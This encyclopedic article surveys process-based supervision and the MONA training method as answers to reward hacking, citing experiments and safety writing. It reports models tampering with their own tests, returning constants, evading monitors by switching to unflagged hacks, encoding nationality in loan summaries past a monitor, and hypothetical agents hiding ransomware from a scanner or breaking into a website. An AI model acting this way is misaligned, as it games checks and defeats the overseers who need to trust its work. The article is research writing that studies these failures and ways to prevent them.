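# Process-based supervision as a remedy for loophole-seeking in AI training

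## Loopholes in outcome rewards and the proposal to reward steps

Process-based supervision trains an AI system by rewarding each step it takes according to how good that step looks to an overseer, instead of rewarding the final result. Machine learning systems rewarded for a measured result often find ways to produce the measurement without the result their designers intended, and proponents offer process-based supervision as a remedy. The idea goes back to writing on AI safety from the mid-2010s, and researchers have since tested versions of it on language models.

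In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing what to do next in any situation; in a language model, the policy is the network itself. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the last action. A *reward* is a number that the training program assigns to the system's behavior, either once at the end of the episode or along the way. After each batch of episodes, the program adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. In one common procedure for language models, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then makes attempts above the average more likely and attempts below it less likely, regardless of how they earned their rewards.

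A *step* is any unit of behavior that gets its own reward, such as a line of reasoning, a message or a tool call. The *overseer* is the person, model or combination of the two that judges the step. *Outcome supervision* rewards a system for its final result, regardless of how the system reached it. *Process supervision* rewards each step for how good it looks to the overseer.

### Reward hacking

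Reward hacking means earning high reward through behavior that the designers would not want if they understood it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists avoiding it as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines integers, using each once, into an expression that equals a target. In one prompt the integers are 44, 19 and 35 and the target is 98, so the answer is 44 + 19 + 35. The prompt contains two short programs. The first has a blank for the expression, and the second tests whether the expression uses every number exactly once and equals the target. The model must return both programs, and it receives full reward if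 its expression passes the test it returned.

This leaves a loophole, because the model can return a test that passes anything instead of solving the puzzle. To detect this, the researchers also ran a separate copy of the test that the model could not edit. They had first primed the model with examples so that training would reliably come across the loopholes, and after this priming it cheated on 4.7% of attempts. Reinforcement learning on the reward alone then led the model to swap in a trivial test on most attempts. Two of the three training runs collapsed, and the model ended up far worse at an honest version of the puzzle than at the start.

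*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem in general terms. Let r\*(x, y) be the true value of output y in response to prompt x, and r̃(x, y) the proxy reward that training uses. The difference between them, Δ = r\* − r̃, is the proxy gap. Reward hacking occurs when optimization moves probability toward outputs that raise r̃ while lowering r\*. The hacks range from padding and flattery, through invented reasoning and manipulation of an AI judge, to tampering with tests and logs, as in the Countdown case.

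Outcome rewards leave loopholes even in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, because the check covers only the final answer. Wang and colleagues point out that a valid derivation and a lucky guess with a fabricated justification then receive the same score, so training does not favor the derivation. Much of the interest in rewarding steps starts from this observation.

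### Forbidding one loophole at a time

In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, the early AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why he expected the obvious response to loopholes, penalizing them, to fail. He imagines an AI whose goal is to produce human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. With more computing power, it considers a wider range of actions and starts to plan how to administer heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it considers researching a new drug that is not on the list. Later patches lead it to build a separate machine that gives people heroin, then to pay humans to do so, then to plan an advertising campaign. After one more penalty, the AI goes back to helping people take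 out the garbage. The problem seems solved until the AI becomes capable enough to find an option in a category that nobody had thought to penalize.

Suppose an objective U₁ has its optimum at X₁, which the designers dislike. They add a penalty P₁ that covers X₁, and the new objective U₂ has an acceptable optimum. When the range of available actions grows, U₂ acquires a new optimum X₂, which resembles X₁ but differs just enough to escape P₁. X₂ is the nearest unblocked strategy. According to an earlier version of the entry, preserved in LessWrong's revision history, the system has no hidden preference for the bad feature; the penalty removes the top-ranked option, and the next in the ranking happens to be similar.

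Yudkowsky attached three conditions to this prediction. The system must be searching for whatever satisfies some criterion, so that a substitute can satisfy it too. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbors of a forbidden action. In tic-tac-toe, a designer can forbid the center square and verify that no other square serves the same purpose, but such a check is hopeless for drugs and human brains. The designers must also lack an exact specification of what they value. The rules of chess define a win exactly, so chess programs do not need an endless series of patches. Where the conditions hold, Arbital recommends confining the system to categories of action that people have positively approved, instead of allowing everything not on a blacklist. Process supervision is somewhat similar, because it rewards what an overseer endorses and does not require a list of what the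 overseer would reject.

There is now evidence that language models behave as predicted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a real-world case in which the Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub and AI agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

The Countdown experiment is more informative, because Ward and colleagues controlled exactly which loophole they had closed. Besides the trivial test, the puzzle allows at least two other hacks. The model can delete the part of the test that checks which numbers appear in the expression, so that even the bare expression "98" would pass, or it can replace the puzzle with an easier one and solve that. The researchers built a monitor that caught every trivial test and nothing else, and subtracted reward whenever it flagged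 one. The trivial tests disappeared completely, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have seen a hack rate of zero. But the model had learned to delete the number check instead, on about 26% of attempts, up from 1.6% before reinforcement learning. Changing the size of the penalty made no qualitative difference.

The same thing happened in six toy environments with a much smaller model. In one, the model answers simple questions, such as the color of a banana, and earns a small reward bonus for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor flags all of these words except "indeed". Without a penalty for flagged attempts, the model often used both "indeed" and "actually", but with the penalty it consistently used "indeed". Discarding flagged attempts instead of penalizing them also left hacks that the monitor could not detect.

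These results show that displacement can happen and how, but not how common it is in ordinary training, which Ward and colleagues did not measure. They chose environments and monitors for which penalties were known to fail in this way, and their monitors were simple rules with simple blind spots, not language models acting as judges. They also offer a remedy that does not involve rewarding steps. It leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor's flags to decide which parameters to update. Flagged attempts change only an extra set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. In Countdown, this brought hacking down to 1.6% of attempts, below the starting rate. Process supervision is therefore one of several possible answers to the failure of penalties.

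### A model of why patching falls short

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a theoretical account adapted from economics. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several duties shift effort from the duties an employer finds hard to measure to the ones that are easy to measure. In the AI version, the quality of an output has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent divides a limited budget of effort among all N, with diminishing returns on each.

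The designer places weight wᵢ on quality i, and the evaluation gives it weight rᵢ. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behavior, as opposed to absorbed goals that match the designer's. The agent then acts as if a measured quality had the weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)wᵢ. Relative to the designer's weights, unmeasured qualities always get the lowest weight. Wang and Huang use this to prove that unmeasured qualities never receive more effort than the designer would want, and receive strictly less when returns to effort are the same across qualities. They also prove that the overall result is worse than the best achievable with the same budget.

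Suppose a designer values two qualities equally but only one enters the evaluation, and λ is one half. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the ideal split of effort is 50–50. The agent's effective weights are 1 and 0.5, and it divides its effort in proportion to their squares, so it spends 80% on the measured quality and 20% on the other. Adding the second quality to the evaluation would correct this split, but in a task with many qualities the agent would still put too little effort into whatever the evaluation omits. Wang and Huang call the resulting cycle of patches "whack-a-mole".

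They also argue that the cycle gets worse as agents acquire tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, ten tools give at least 55 qualities and a hundred tools give at least 5,050. A team that ran five checks per tool would cover about 90% of that minimum with ten tools and about 10% with a hundred. The argument depends on evaluation budgets growing more slowly than the square of the number of tools, which the two researchers consider normal.

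The mathematics is sound, but the main result follows fairly directly from the premise that unmeasured qualities weigh less, and the paper contains no experiments. The paper states that the result does not apply where the evaluation covers every quality or where the agent does not respond to evaluation. Its further claim, that sufficiently capable agents will start to degrade the evaluation itself, is a conjecture supported by only a partial argument. The theorem covers any finite evaluation, including an overseer's grading of steps. So although the model explains why patching an outcome reward will not eliminate loopholes, any reason to expect step rewards to do better must come from another argument.

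### Outcome and process as ends of a spectrum

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made such an argument in 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, from Ought, which was then developing the AI research assistant Elicit. They describe a spectrum that runs from systems that developers optimize end to end based on final results to systems built from subtasks that people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning in each subtask.

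Their example of a business advisor shows the difference. An outcome-based advisor would learn to make decisions about trades, product launches and hiring from the returns that followed, so it would favor actions that look good in hindsight. A process-based advisor would learn to imitate actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has evaluated them thoroughly with the help of AI tools. If a product launch raised returns by misleading customers, the outcome-based advisor would be rewarded whether or not anyone learned why returns rose, while the process-based advisor would be rewarded only if the supervisor had judged the proposal to be a good idea beforehand.

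A mixed design falls between purely process-based and purely outcome-based systems. People select several actions that look about equally good beforehand, and the system chooses among them by predicting long-term metrics. Ought expected most real systems to fall somewhere between the two extremes. The mixed system still optimizes a measured outcome, but it can exploit a loophole only through an action that looked good enough for people to select. Systems that use neural networks also can't be fully process-based, because training adjusts a network's internal parts in whatever way improves the performance of the whole network. Supervising steps therefore controls what passes between components, but has much less control over what happens inside them.

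People often rely on process when they cannot learn from results. Engineers had not watched many similar telescopes unfold, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood its modules and deployment plan. Ought argued from such cases that supervising the process may be the only option for long-range forecasts, policy decisions and much research, where outcome data arrive too late or never. This practical argument is separate from the safety argument, which applies even where outcome data are plentiful.

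### The safety argument

In outline, the argument has three premises.

1. Outcome measures do not fully separate "seems good" from "is good". Nobody can specify a long-term objective such as avoiding every side effect that people would dislike if they understood it, so developers train on proxies.
2. Strong optimization finds the difference. As systems become more capable, more and more effort goes into raising the proxy scores. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution raises them more easily than honest work does, this will eventually happen.
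3. If training optimizes no outcome measure, there is no outcome measure to game. Where developers understand the role of each component, and have chosen each one because of reasons to think it will fill that role well, the system may avoid the failure.

Few people dispute that outcome measures are imperfect, and the Countdown test is a clear example. The claim about strong optimization was largely a forecast when Ought published it, and Ought noted in the same post that AI systems good at gaming metrics did not yet exist. The 2026 experiments have made that remark outdated. They support the forecast on a small scale, though not its extreme cases, such as the corruption of institutions.

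The third premise is the one that later evidence has to test, although it is close to a truism as a statement about outcome measures. Training must still optimize something, and process supervision optimizes the overseer's approval, which is itself a proxy because a step can seem good to the overseer without being good. Ought headed the argument "safety by construction", but claimed in the text only that developers "may be able to avoid" the failure. For the stronger reading to hold, approval of steps must be harder to game than a measure of results, and results must not affect the reward for each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come after it, so a system can still gain from a step that sets up a later payoff, unless the trainer uses myopic optimization, which credits each step only with its own reward. Steps that look good individually must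 also add up to a whole that the overseer would accept.

### Approval-directed agents and the use of small steps

Ought presented little of this as new and gave most of the credit to Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and to the researcher Jon Uesato. Christiano had set out the central idea in a 2014 essay, preserved on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. The essay describes an overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent, by contrast, picks actions for their expected consequences, including ones that Hugh could not have anticipated.

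Christiano expected this design to fail less badly. If developers give a goal-directed agent a slightly wrong goal, the agent works against them and has a motive to hide the problem. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur merely does sloppy work, and someone soon notices. However, the design limits performance, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them. In chess, he would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones exist. Christiano proposed to address this by improving Hugh's judgment. Because Hugh's consideration is hypothetical, it can include hours of thought, powerful computers and many assistants. Hugh can also rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore, and let the final move follow from those choices.

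Christiano saw that an agent that maximizes Hugh's approval might find and take actions that Hugh rates highly because he does not understand them. He proposed that Arthur's internal reasoning should also follow Hugh's approval, so that Arthur would not look for such errors in Hugh's ratings. He thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without goal-directed behavior arising inside it.

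Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the same issue in the comments on Arbital's entry about unblocked strategies. Christiano agreed that maximizing an objective with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", and concluded that developers should not build systems that maximize an explicitly defined objective. Yudkowsky suspected that approval-directed agents would turn out to be maximizers over a rich space of options once someone worked out the architecture in more detail. If Yudkowsky is right, these agents would still find the nearest unblocked strategy, which would now be the approved action closest to what the overseer would reject.

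Ought's version relies much more heavily on dividing the work. Ought described the fundamental problem as reducing long tasks to short ones that are meaningful on their own, an approach known as factored cognition. Its example is the question of whether to take iron supplements. The system first clarifies the question and searches for papers. For each study, it then checks whether the study addresses the question, whether it is a randomized trial or an analysis of several, and whether the risk of bias is acceptable. It drops the studies that fail and synthesizes the rest. A person can demonstrate or grade any of these subtasks without knowing whether iron supplements work, so training can proceed without outcome data. However, the method works only to the extent that tasks can be divided this way.

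A system made of small parts can still be hard to understand as a whole. Christiano noted in Arbital's essay that a system composed of approval-directed parts differs from a single approval-directed agent, because the system may make decisions too subtle for Hugh, its overseer, to understand. He counted this as an advantage, since it allows the system to become more capable than Hugh. It also means that Hugh can approve of every part and still miss what the parts do together.

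## How ignoring later rewards removes the incentive

Step rewards alone do not close loopholes if training adds them up over an episode, because an early step then gets credit for making later rewards too easy to earn. For example, a language model might solve programming problems in two steps. It first writes tests, each pairing an input with the correct output, and a grader scores them. It then writes the program, and its second reward is the share of those tests that the program passes. The designers want tests that cover the whole problem, but the model can write correct tests so trivial that a program solving only a small part of the problem passes them all. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used this task in one of their experiments in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper that introduced a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The method combines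 myopic optimization, which ignores later rewards, with an overseer's forecast of how useful each step will be.

### Single-step and multi-step hacks

Farquhar and colleagues define a *single-step reward hack* as one undesired action that earns a high reward. They define a *multi-step reward hack* as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward over several steps, at least two of which are jointly necessary for that total but individually insufficient.

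Writing trivial tests and then an incomplete program is a multi-step hack. Trivial tests may not be rated highly on their own, and an incomplete program would fail thorough tests, so the model benefits only from doing both. The same task also allows a single-step hack, in which the program checks which test input it has received and returns the expected output from a list. This works with any tests, so the model does not need to prepare for it in the first step. A chatbot that agrees with a user's mistaken belief because users rate agreement highly also commits a single-step hack.

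A step ends when the system receives a reward, or a response from its environment that it could use to choose its next action. A single request to a website is therefore a step, and so is an hour of thinking without outside contact.

### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) aims for a policy that satisfies

π(sᵢ) = argmaxₐ { r(sᵢ, a) + E[ Σⱼ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ] }, with j running from i + 1 to T.

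The state sᵢ is the information available to the system at step i, such as the problem and any tests it has already written. The policy π maps this state to an action. The letter a stands for a candidate action, aⱼ for the action the policy takes at a later step j, and argmaxₐ picks the candidate that makes the expression in braces largest. The first term, r(sᵢ, a), is the reward for the current step. The second is the expected sum of the rewards for later steps through the last one, T, where E denotes the average over the ways the episode might continue under the same policy. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each later reward according to how many steps away it is.

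Myopic optimization drops the second term, which amounts to setting γ to 0. On its own, this would make many tasks impossible to learn. If a task pays only on completion, every earlier step has a reward of zero, and training cannot distinguish good early steps from bad ones. MONA therefore adds a forecast to the current reward:

π(sᵢ) = argmaxₐ { rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a) }.

The instantaneous reward, rᴵ, comes from the task itself, such as a reward for passing tests. The approval, rᴬ, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without observing what the action leads to. In practice, a grader may give one score that covers both.

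Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025), in a blog post also titled *MONA*, distinguish two ways a system can learn to take the future into account. One is through optimization, where training reinforces actions that lead to later rewards, including by routes nobody foresaw. The other is through the reward itself, where an overseer predicts that an action will be useful and rewards it for that reason. The MONA method keeps only the second, so the system can still carry out long plans, but training gives it no incentive to adopt a plan whose merits the overseer cannot see.

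A theoretical result in the paper shows that if the approval equaled the exact value of all later rewards under the best possible policy, MONA would find that policy. Myopic optimization therefore does not have to produce short-sighted behavior. But if the task's rewards contained a loophole, the highest-reward policy would exploit it, and MONA would learn to do the same. The protection depends on the overseer forecasting how much a step helps with the intended task rather than how high the eventual score will be.

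What the feedback measures is a separate choice from how many earlier steps it is used to train. Even if every reward is an overseer's approval, training on the sum of an episode's rewards teaches the system to use early steps to make later approval easier to win. For example, an agent could begin with a vague specification so that the overseer would later find little to object to in the work. To isolate the effect of myopic optimization, Farquhar and colleagues gave it and ordinary RL identical rewards in their main experiments and changed only whether later rewards were used to train earlier steps. That change alone prevented the multi-step hacks that ordinary RL produced.

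### A worked example

Suppose a model writes tests and then a program that must pass them. The grader gives thorough tests 0.8, but they are hard to pass, so the program earns only 0.5. Trivial tests get 0.7, and the program then earns 1.0. Ordinary RL without discounting uses the total reward, which is 1.3 with thorough tests and 1.7 with trivial ones, so it makes trivial tests more likely even though the grader correctly scored them lower. Myopic optimization uses only the 0.8 and 0.7 given to the tests themselves, so it makes thorough tests more likely. The program's reward still affects how the model learns to write programs, but not how it learns to choose tests.

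Mild discounting would not help. Trivial tests earn more total reward whenever 0.7 + γ is greater than 0.8 + 0.5γ, which is true for any γ above 0.2, and developers usually set γ close to 1. A stricter grader could help, but it would have to score the trivial tests below 0.3 to offset their gain in the second step.

The outcome under myopic optimization depends on how the grader ranks the two kinds of test:

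| Grader's scores for the tests | Ordinary RL compares totals | Myopic optimization compares first-step scores |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough 0.8, trivial 0.7 | 1.3 with 1.7: favors trivial | 0.8 with 0.7: favors thorough |
| Thorough 0.8, trivial 0.8 | 1.3 with 1.8: favors trivial | 0.8 with 0.8: no push either way |
| Thorough 0.8, trivial 0.9 | 1.3 with 1.9: favors trivial | 0.8 with 0.9: favors trivial |

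A grader that checks only whether each test is correct, not how much of the problem the tests cover, would give both trivial and thorough tests 0.8. Myopic optimization then leaves the model's existing habits unchanged, while ordinary RL still pushes it toward trivial tests. MONA's main advantage over penalties, which work only if somebody can recognize the bad behavior, is that the overseer can overlook the hack, provided that the steps leading to it do not look better than the alternatives. If the grader prefers trivial tests, perhaps because they are short and clear, writing them becomes a single-step hack, and MONA reinforces it.

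Farquhar and colleagues give a more dramatic example of an overseer who overlooks something. An agent that earns money by operating a computer discovers that it can profit from emails containing ransomware, and its developers use a scanner to check everything it sends for malicious code. If they train the agent against the scanner with ordinary RL, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for compressing a file unless the overseer sees some use in it, even if the overseer has never thought of compression as a way to evade scanners. This assumes that compressing and sending are separate steps. If the agent did both in one step, and the scanner's penalty were part of that step's reward, compression would increase that reward and MONA would reinforce it.

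### Which incentives remain

The paper states the change in incentives as a theorem about causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if it could get more reward by controlling that variable directly. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action, through the variable, to a reward that counts toward that action.

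In ordinary RL, an action affects the immediate state, which affects the next state, and so on to the end of the episode. Each state also affects a reward that the agent is trained to maximize, so the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward. MONA trains the agent to maximize only the current instantaneous reward and the current approval. The agent therefore has a control incentive over these two and the immediate state that determines them, but not over any later state or reward. Trivial tests still make the second step easier, but the second reward no longer reinforces writing them.

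The proof takes only a few lines because the objective already leaves out later rewards. The theorem describes what training rewards, but a trained network can still acquire goals that its rewards do not directly encourage, a problem known as goal misgeneralization. The theorem also assumes that the approval does not depend on what happens later, so the diagram for MONA has no arrow from later states to the approval. If the overseer waits to see how a step turns out before scoring it, the diagram gains that arrow and the incentive to influence later events returns.

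The agent also keeps its incentive to influence the current approval, because it gains by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well, whether or not it will. But it gains nothing now from making the rater easier to persuade at a later step.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) compares such an agent to a very strange employee. While writing an email, the employee believes that the world will end just before it is sent, and that the boss will then judge whether sending it would have been right for the project. The world does not end, and the employee believes the same thing about the next email. The employee cares whether the recipient reads an email only because the boss may take that into account. Byrnes points out that even a lazy or corrupt person, unlike this employee, cares a little about next week's meeting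 with the boss.

MONA thus reduces the problem of multi-step hacks to one of single-step hacks, which helps only if single-step hacks are easier to handle. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that a single action offers fewer ways to tamper with the evaluation, and that a sequence of actions can lead to situations no human has encountered, where the consequences are hard to judge. A single action can also do less damage, because developers choose how large the steps are.

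These arguments depend on the choice of step size. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than any action that could do unacceptable harm. A turn of dialogue or a single web request is often a natural unit. They acknowledge that steps may have to be very small for systems far more capable than people, and that nobody knows the limit.

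### Longer horizons and ratings of single replies

Developers can also choose a setting between MONA and ordinary RL. The *optimization horizon* is the number of steps, including the current one, whose rewards count toward the current step. MONA has a horizon of 1, and ordinary RL has a horizon that extends to the end of the episode. With a horizon of 5, a step gets credit for its own instantaneous reward and those of the next four steps. The overseer's approval at the end of that stretch replaces all later rewards.

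A horizon can give nearby rewards full weight and exclude distant ones, whereas discounting reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, so a large enough distant payoff can still matter. In the programming task, a horizon of 2 is enough to restore the full incentive to write trivial tests, because the payoff comes one step after the tests. If ten other steps came between the tests and the program, the program's reward would count toward the tests only at a horizon of 12 or more.

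However, any horizon above 1 weakens the guarantee, even if the reward lies beyond that horizon. The distant reward still shapes what the system learns to do at the steps in between, and the rewards for those steps count when the system is trained on the current step. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect influence to be milder than direct optimization, but they consider its effects hard to predict.

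A longer horizon usually makes a system more capable and gives it more scope for multi-step hacks, as happened in the paper's experiment with a simple grid world. One exception is a small decision problem constructed for the paper, in which a horizon of 1 leads to a total reward of 91 and a horizon of 2 leads to −91, because the path that looks better over two steps ends badly.

At a horizon of 1, MONA closely resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. People rate single replies, and training makes highly rated replies more likely, regardless of how the conversation continues. This gives a chatbot no incentive to use one reply to set up better ratings for later ones. As with MONA, the chatbot can still exploit the rating of a single reply, for example through flattery.

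People who rate chatbots usually judge whether a reply is good in itself, while an overseer in MONA predicts how useful an action will be for the rest of a longer task. MONA can also use rewards from the task, such as the share of tests passed. With a longer horizon, it can optimize these rewards over several steps before relying on the overseer's approval to account for later effects.

### Auditing steps before they happen

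Before MONA, Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy described a version of the idea in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). He proposed asking an AI for a plan that looks good to humans and rewarding it for how good the plan looks, not for how well it works. The AI can then raise its reward illegitimately only by influencing how a person reads and approves the plan.

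That description covered a single plan. Byrnes had a long exchange with Karnofsky about how the method would work for an AI that acts repeatedly, and reconstructed the procedure roughly as follows:

1. The AI thinks in isolation. It cannot contact people or send data to the internet, though it may consult a stored copy of the web.
2. It proposes a step that it cannot take in isolation, such as sending a particular email.
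3. In a small fraction of cases, overseers pause the process and judge how reasonable the step looks, for instance by comparing it with alternatives that the AI generates from the same point. They do this before anyone carries out the step.
4. Training updates the AI on that judgment, but only for what it did since the previous step. Everything earlier counts as fixed.
5. A person or a simple script carries out the step, and the cycle begins again.

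The AI can act on the world between audits without waiting for anyone, so it is isolated only while it thinks. The restriction on updates makes the procedure myopic, and the overseers' judgment of the proposed step serves as the approval. Byrnes asked in the comments on the MONA blog post whether MONA was the same idea, and a member of the team confirmed that it was.

Byrnes and Karnofsky disagreed about whether the isolation was essential. Byrnes imagined an AI with unrestricted internet access whose task is to design a cheaper lidar unit, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Before proposing its first step, the AI breaks into a website to read a paywalled textbook on cutting manufacturing costs. The overseers see only the proposal, which is better because of the textbook. When they reward it, training also reinforces the break-in.

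Karnofsky replied in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies* that the restriction could apply only to the audits. The AI would generate the alternatives for an audit without a browser or other tools, while its ordinary actions would remain unrestricted.

MONA's definition of a step offers another way to handle the case. A website's response ends a step, so each request in the break-in would be a separate step. The overseer would judge each request on its own, and no request would get credit for the improved proposal that came later.

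### The hidden process inside a step

Byrnes also objected to the word "process", writing that the term "process-based" is, from one perspective, "almost a shell game". The sequence of an AI's proposals looks like a process that people can follow, but each proposal is also the outcome of thinking that nobody has seen. An AI that thinks for five hours and then proposes an email might have spent that time working out how to subvert the whole arrangement, with the email as its first move.

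Byrnes asked Karnofsky how many steps it takes to sit on a couch for an hour and then write down a plan. The answer could be one if a step is any amount of thinking that ends in something people can inspect, or thousands if a step must be so small and straightforward that no dangerous planning fits inside it. Byrnes argued that only very short steps, or tools for examining the AI's internal workings, could justify the stricter definition. He suspected that the proposal sounded safe because it relied on the stricter definition without justifying it.

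Karnofsky replied that he did not use the stricter meaning. His method restricts the AI's feedback rather than its thinking. The AI has plenty of room to plan something harmful, but training never rewards it for what such a plan achieves. He hoped that a system would be less likely to develop harmful behavior if training did not specifically reinforce it. In Byrnes's reading, restricting only feedback distinguishes Karnofsky's version from Ought's, which relies on limiting the amount of opaque processing within each part.

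The reply works if one accepts its modest aim, as Byrnes largely did. He agreed that the method addresses one danger, in which an AI happens to do something slightly harmful, such as gaining influence by manipulation, and performs better as a result. If nobody notices, training reinforces the behavior, and the AI repeats it more often and more boldly. An update that covers only isolated thinking cannot start this process, because it never reinforces the AI's actions for their effects in the world.

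Within a step, however, training still rewards effective planning, inventive strategies and accurate predictions of how the auditors will react, since all of these improve the next proposal. Byrnes expected the AI's explanations of its proposals to become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the auditors could not check them. He considered this much less dangerous than an AI that manipulates people into helping it escape. Still, the AI could use its planning skills for other purposes if it developed goals beyond the next audit. Shortening its hidden thinking would ease that worry, but Byrnes doubted that an AI limited to brief thoughts could accomplish much.

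## Experiments comparing myopic and ordinary training

If the argument about incentives is right, two copies of a model trained on identical rewards should learn to behave differently when only one gets credit for later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments. The first is the programming task in which a model writes its own tests. In the second, a language model summarizes a loan application and then decides whether to grant the loan. In the third, an agent on a small grid pushes boxes into a hole in view of a camera. The researchers built a multi-step hack into each environment and added a separate check for whether the agent used it.

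### Identical rewards for both methods

Each language task has two steps, each with its own reward. To train with MONA, the researchers split every recorded episode into two one-step episodes and then ran the usual update, so the first step received credit only for its own reward. Both methods used the same graders and scoring rules.

Any difference in results therefore comes from whether training carries the second reward back to the first step, not from a more capable overseer or extra information. The ordinary RL runs also test process supervision without myopia, because a grader scored their first steps too.

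In these tasks, the first-step score served as the approval, since good tests or an unbiased summary matter only for what they contribute to the final program or decision. The team did not collect a separate forecast from an overseer. Both scores were deliberately narrow, so the experiments also tested MONA with an overseer who misses a great deal.

### Writing tests and then a program

Test-driven development is the practice of writing tests before the program. In this experiment, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 649 short Python problems, such as deciding whether a triangle is isosceles, and kept another 500 for evaluation. Each problem came with ten to twenty reference tests, which did not affect the rewards.

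The model wrote ten tests for each problem. A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash gave each test 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 points if only one of these held, and 0 if neither did. The average score was the main part of the first reward. The scores did not depend on how much of the problem the tests covered. The second reward was the share of these tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

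The researchers gave the test-writing reward a tenth of the weight of the programming reward. Under ordinary RL, even if a grader had scored trivial tests at zero, the model would have lost no more reward than by failing one of its own ten tests.

At first, the model wrote tests that were correct but rather narrow, and programs that had obvious mistakes. One program that was supposed to return the smaller of two numbers, for instance, returned the larger. After 300 to 400 training steps, both methods had improved the programs, but the tests had begun to differ. One problem asked for a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of each word in a text. The model trained with ordinary RL tested the function only on single words and the empty string. The MONA model also tested it on whole sentences, single letters and a string of spaces.

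By about 500 steps, the ordinary RL model was clearly hacking. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both input and expected output. Its program returned the input unchanged, which passes that test but fails on any unsorted list. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary RL model settled on repeating one test ten times and returning a constant.

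The researchers note that the length penalty probably strengthened this behavior. The penalty was between 0.2 and 1.0 for typical programs, so a very short wrong program could gain a lot from brevity alone.

The team trained each method ten times with different random seeds. MONA ended with a lower measured reward than ordinary RL but produced better programs, which scored higher on the reference tests. Both sets of models tried the multi-step hack during training, so lack of exposure does not explain why the MONA models didn't adopt it.

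The grader did not reward the MONA models for choosing broad tests, and it may even have scored trivial ones slightly higher because they are easier to get right. MONA does not discourage the single-step hack of listing the expected outputs, but the length penalty probably did here, because such a list takes many characters.

### Loan decisions and a hidden signal

The loan task represents a different worry, that a model might hide its real reasons in text that looks innocent to a monitor. Gemini 1.5 Flash first read an application and summarized the factors that mattered, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. It was supposed to ignore nationality. A frozen copy of the model rated each summary from 0 to 10 for discussing or alluding to nationality, and the first reward was a penalty of up to 1 based on that rating. The second reward was +1 if the decision matched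 the label in the data and −1 if it did not.

To give the model an incentive to use nationality, the researchers labeled each generated application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" if not, then flipped 30% of the labels at random. They then made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. Cash flow therefore predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. A model that relied only on cash flow could get an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so a higher average meant that nationality was influencing the decisions.

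Across five seeds per method, MONA reached roughly 0.4 and ordinary RL went higher. The monitor almost never penalized either, with penalties below 0.002 out of 1. A developer who watched only the monitor would have concluded that neither model was using nationality.

To establish that nationality caused the decisions, the team changed it in each application and left everything else alone, including the label that counted as correct. Since the second step saw only the summary, a change in nationality could alter the decision only if the summary carried some trace of it. The expected scores for two idealized models show how the check works:

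| What the model relies on | Average reward on the original applications | Average reward after swapping nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow only | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Nationality only | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The reward of the models trained with ordinary RL fell sharply after the swap, while that of the MONA models stayed about the same.

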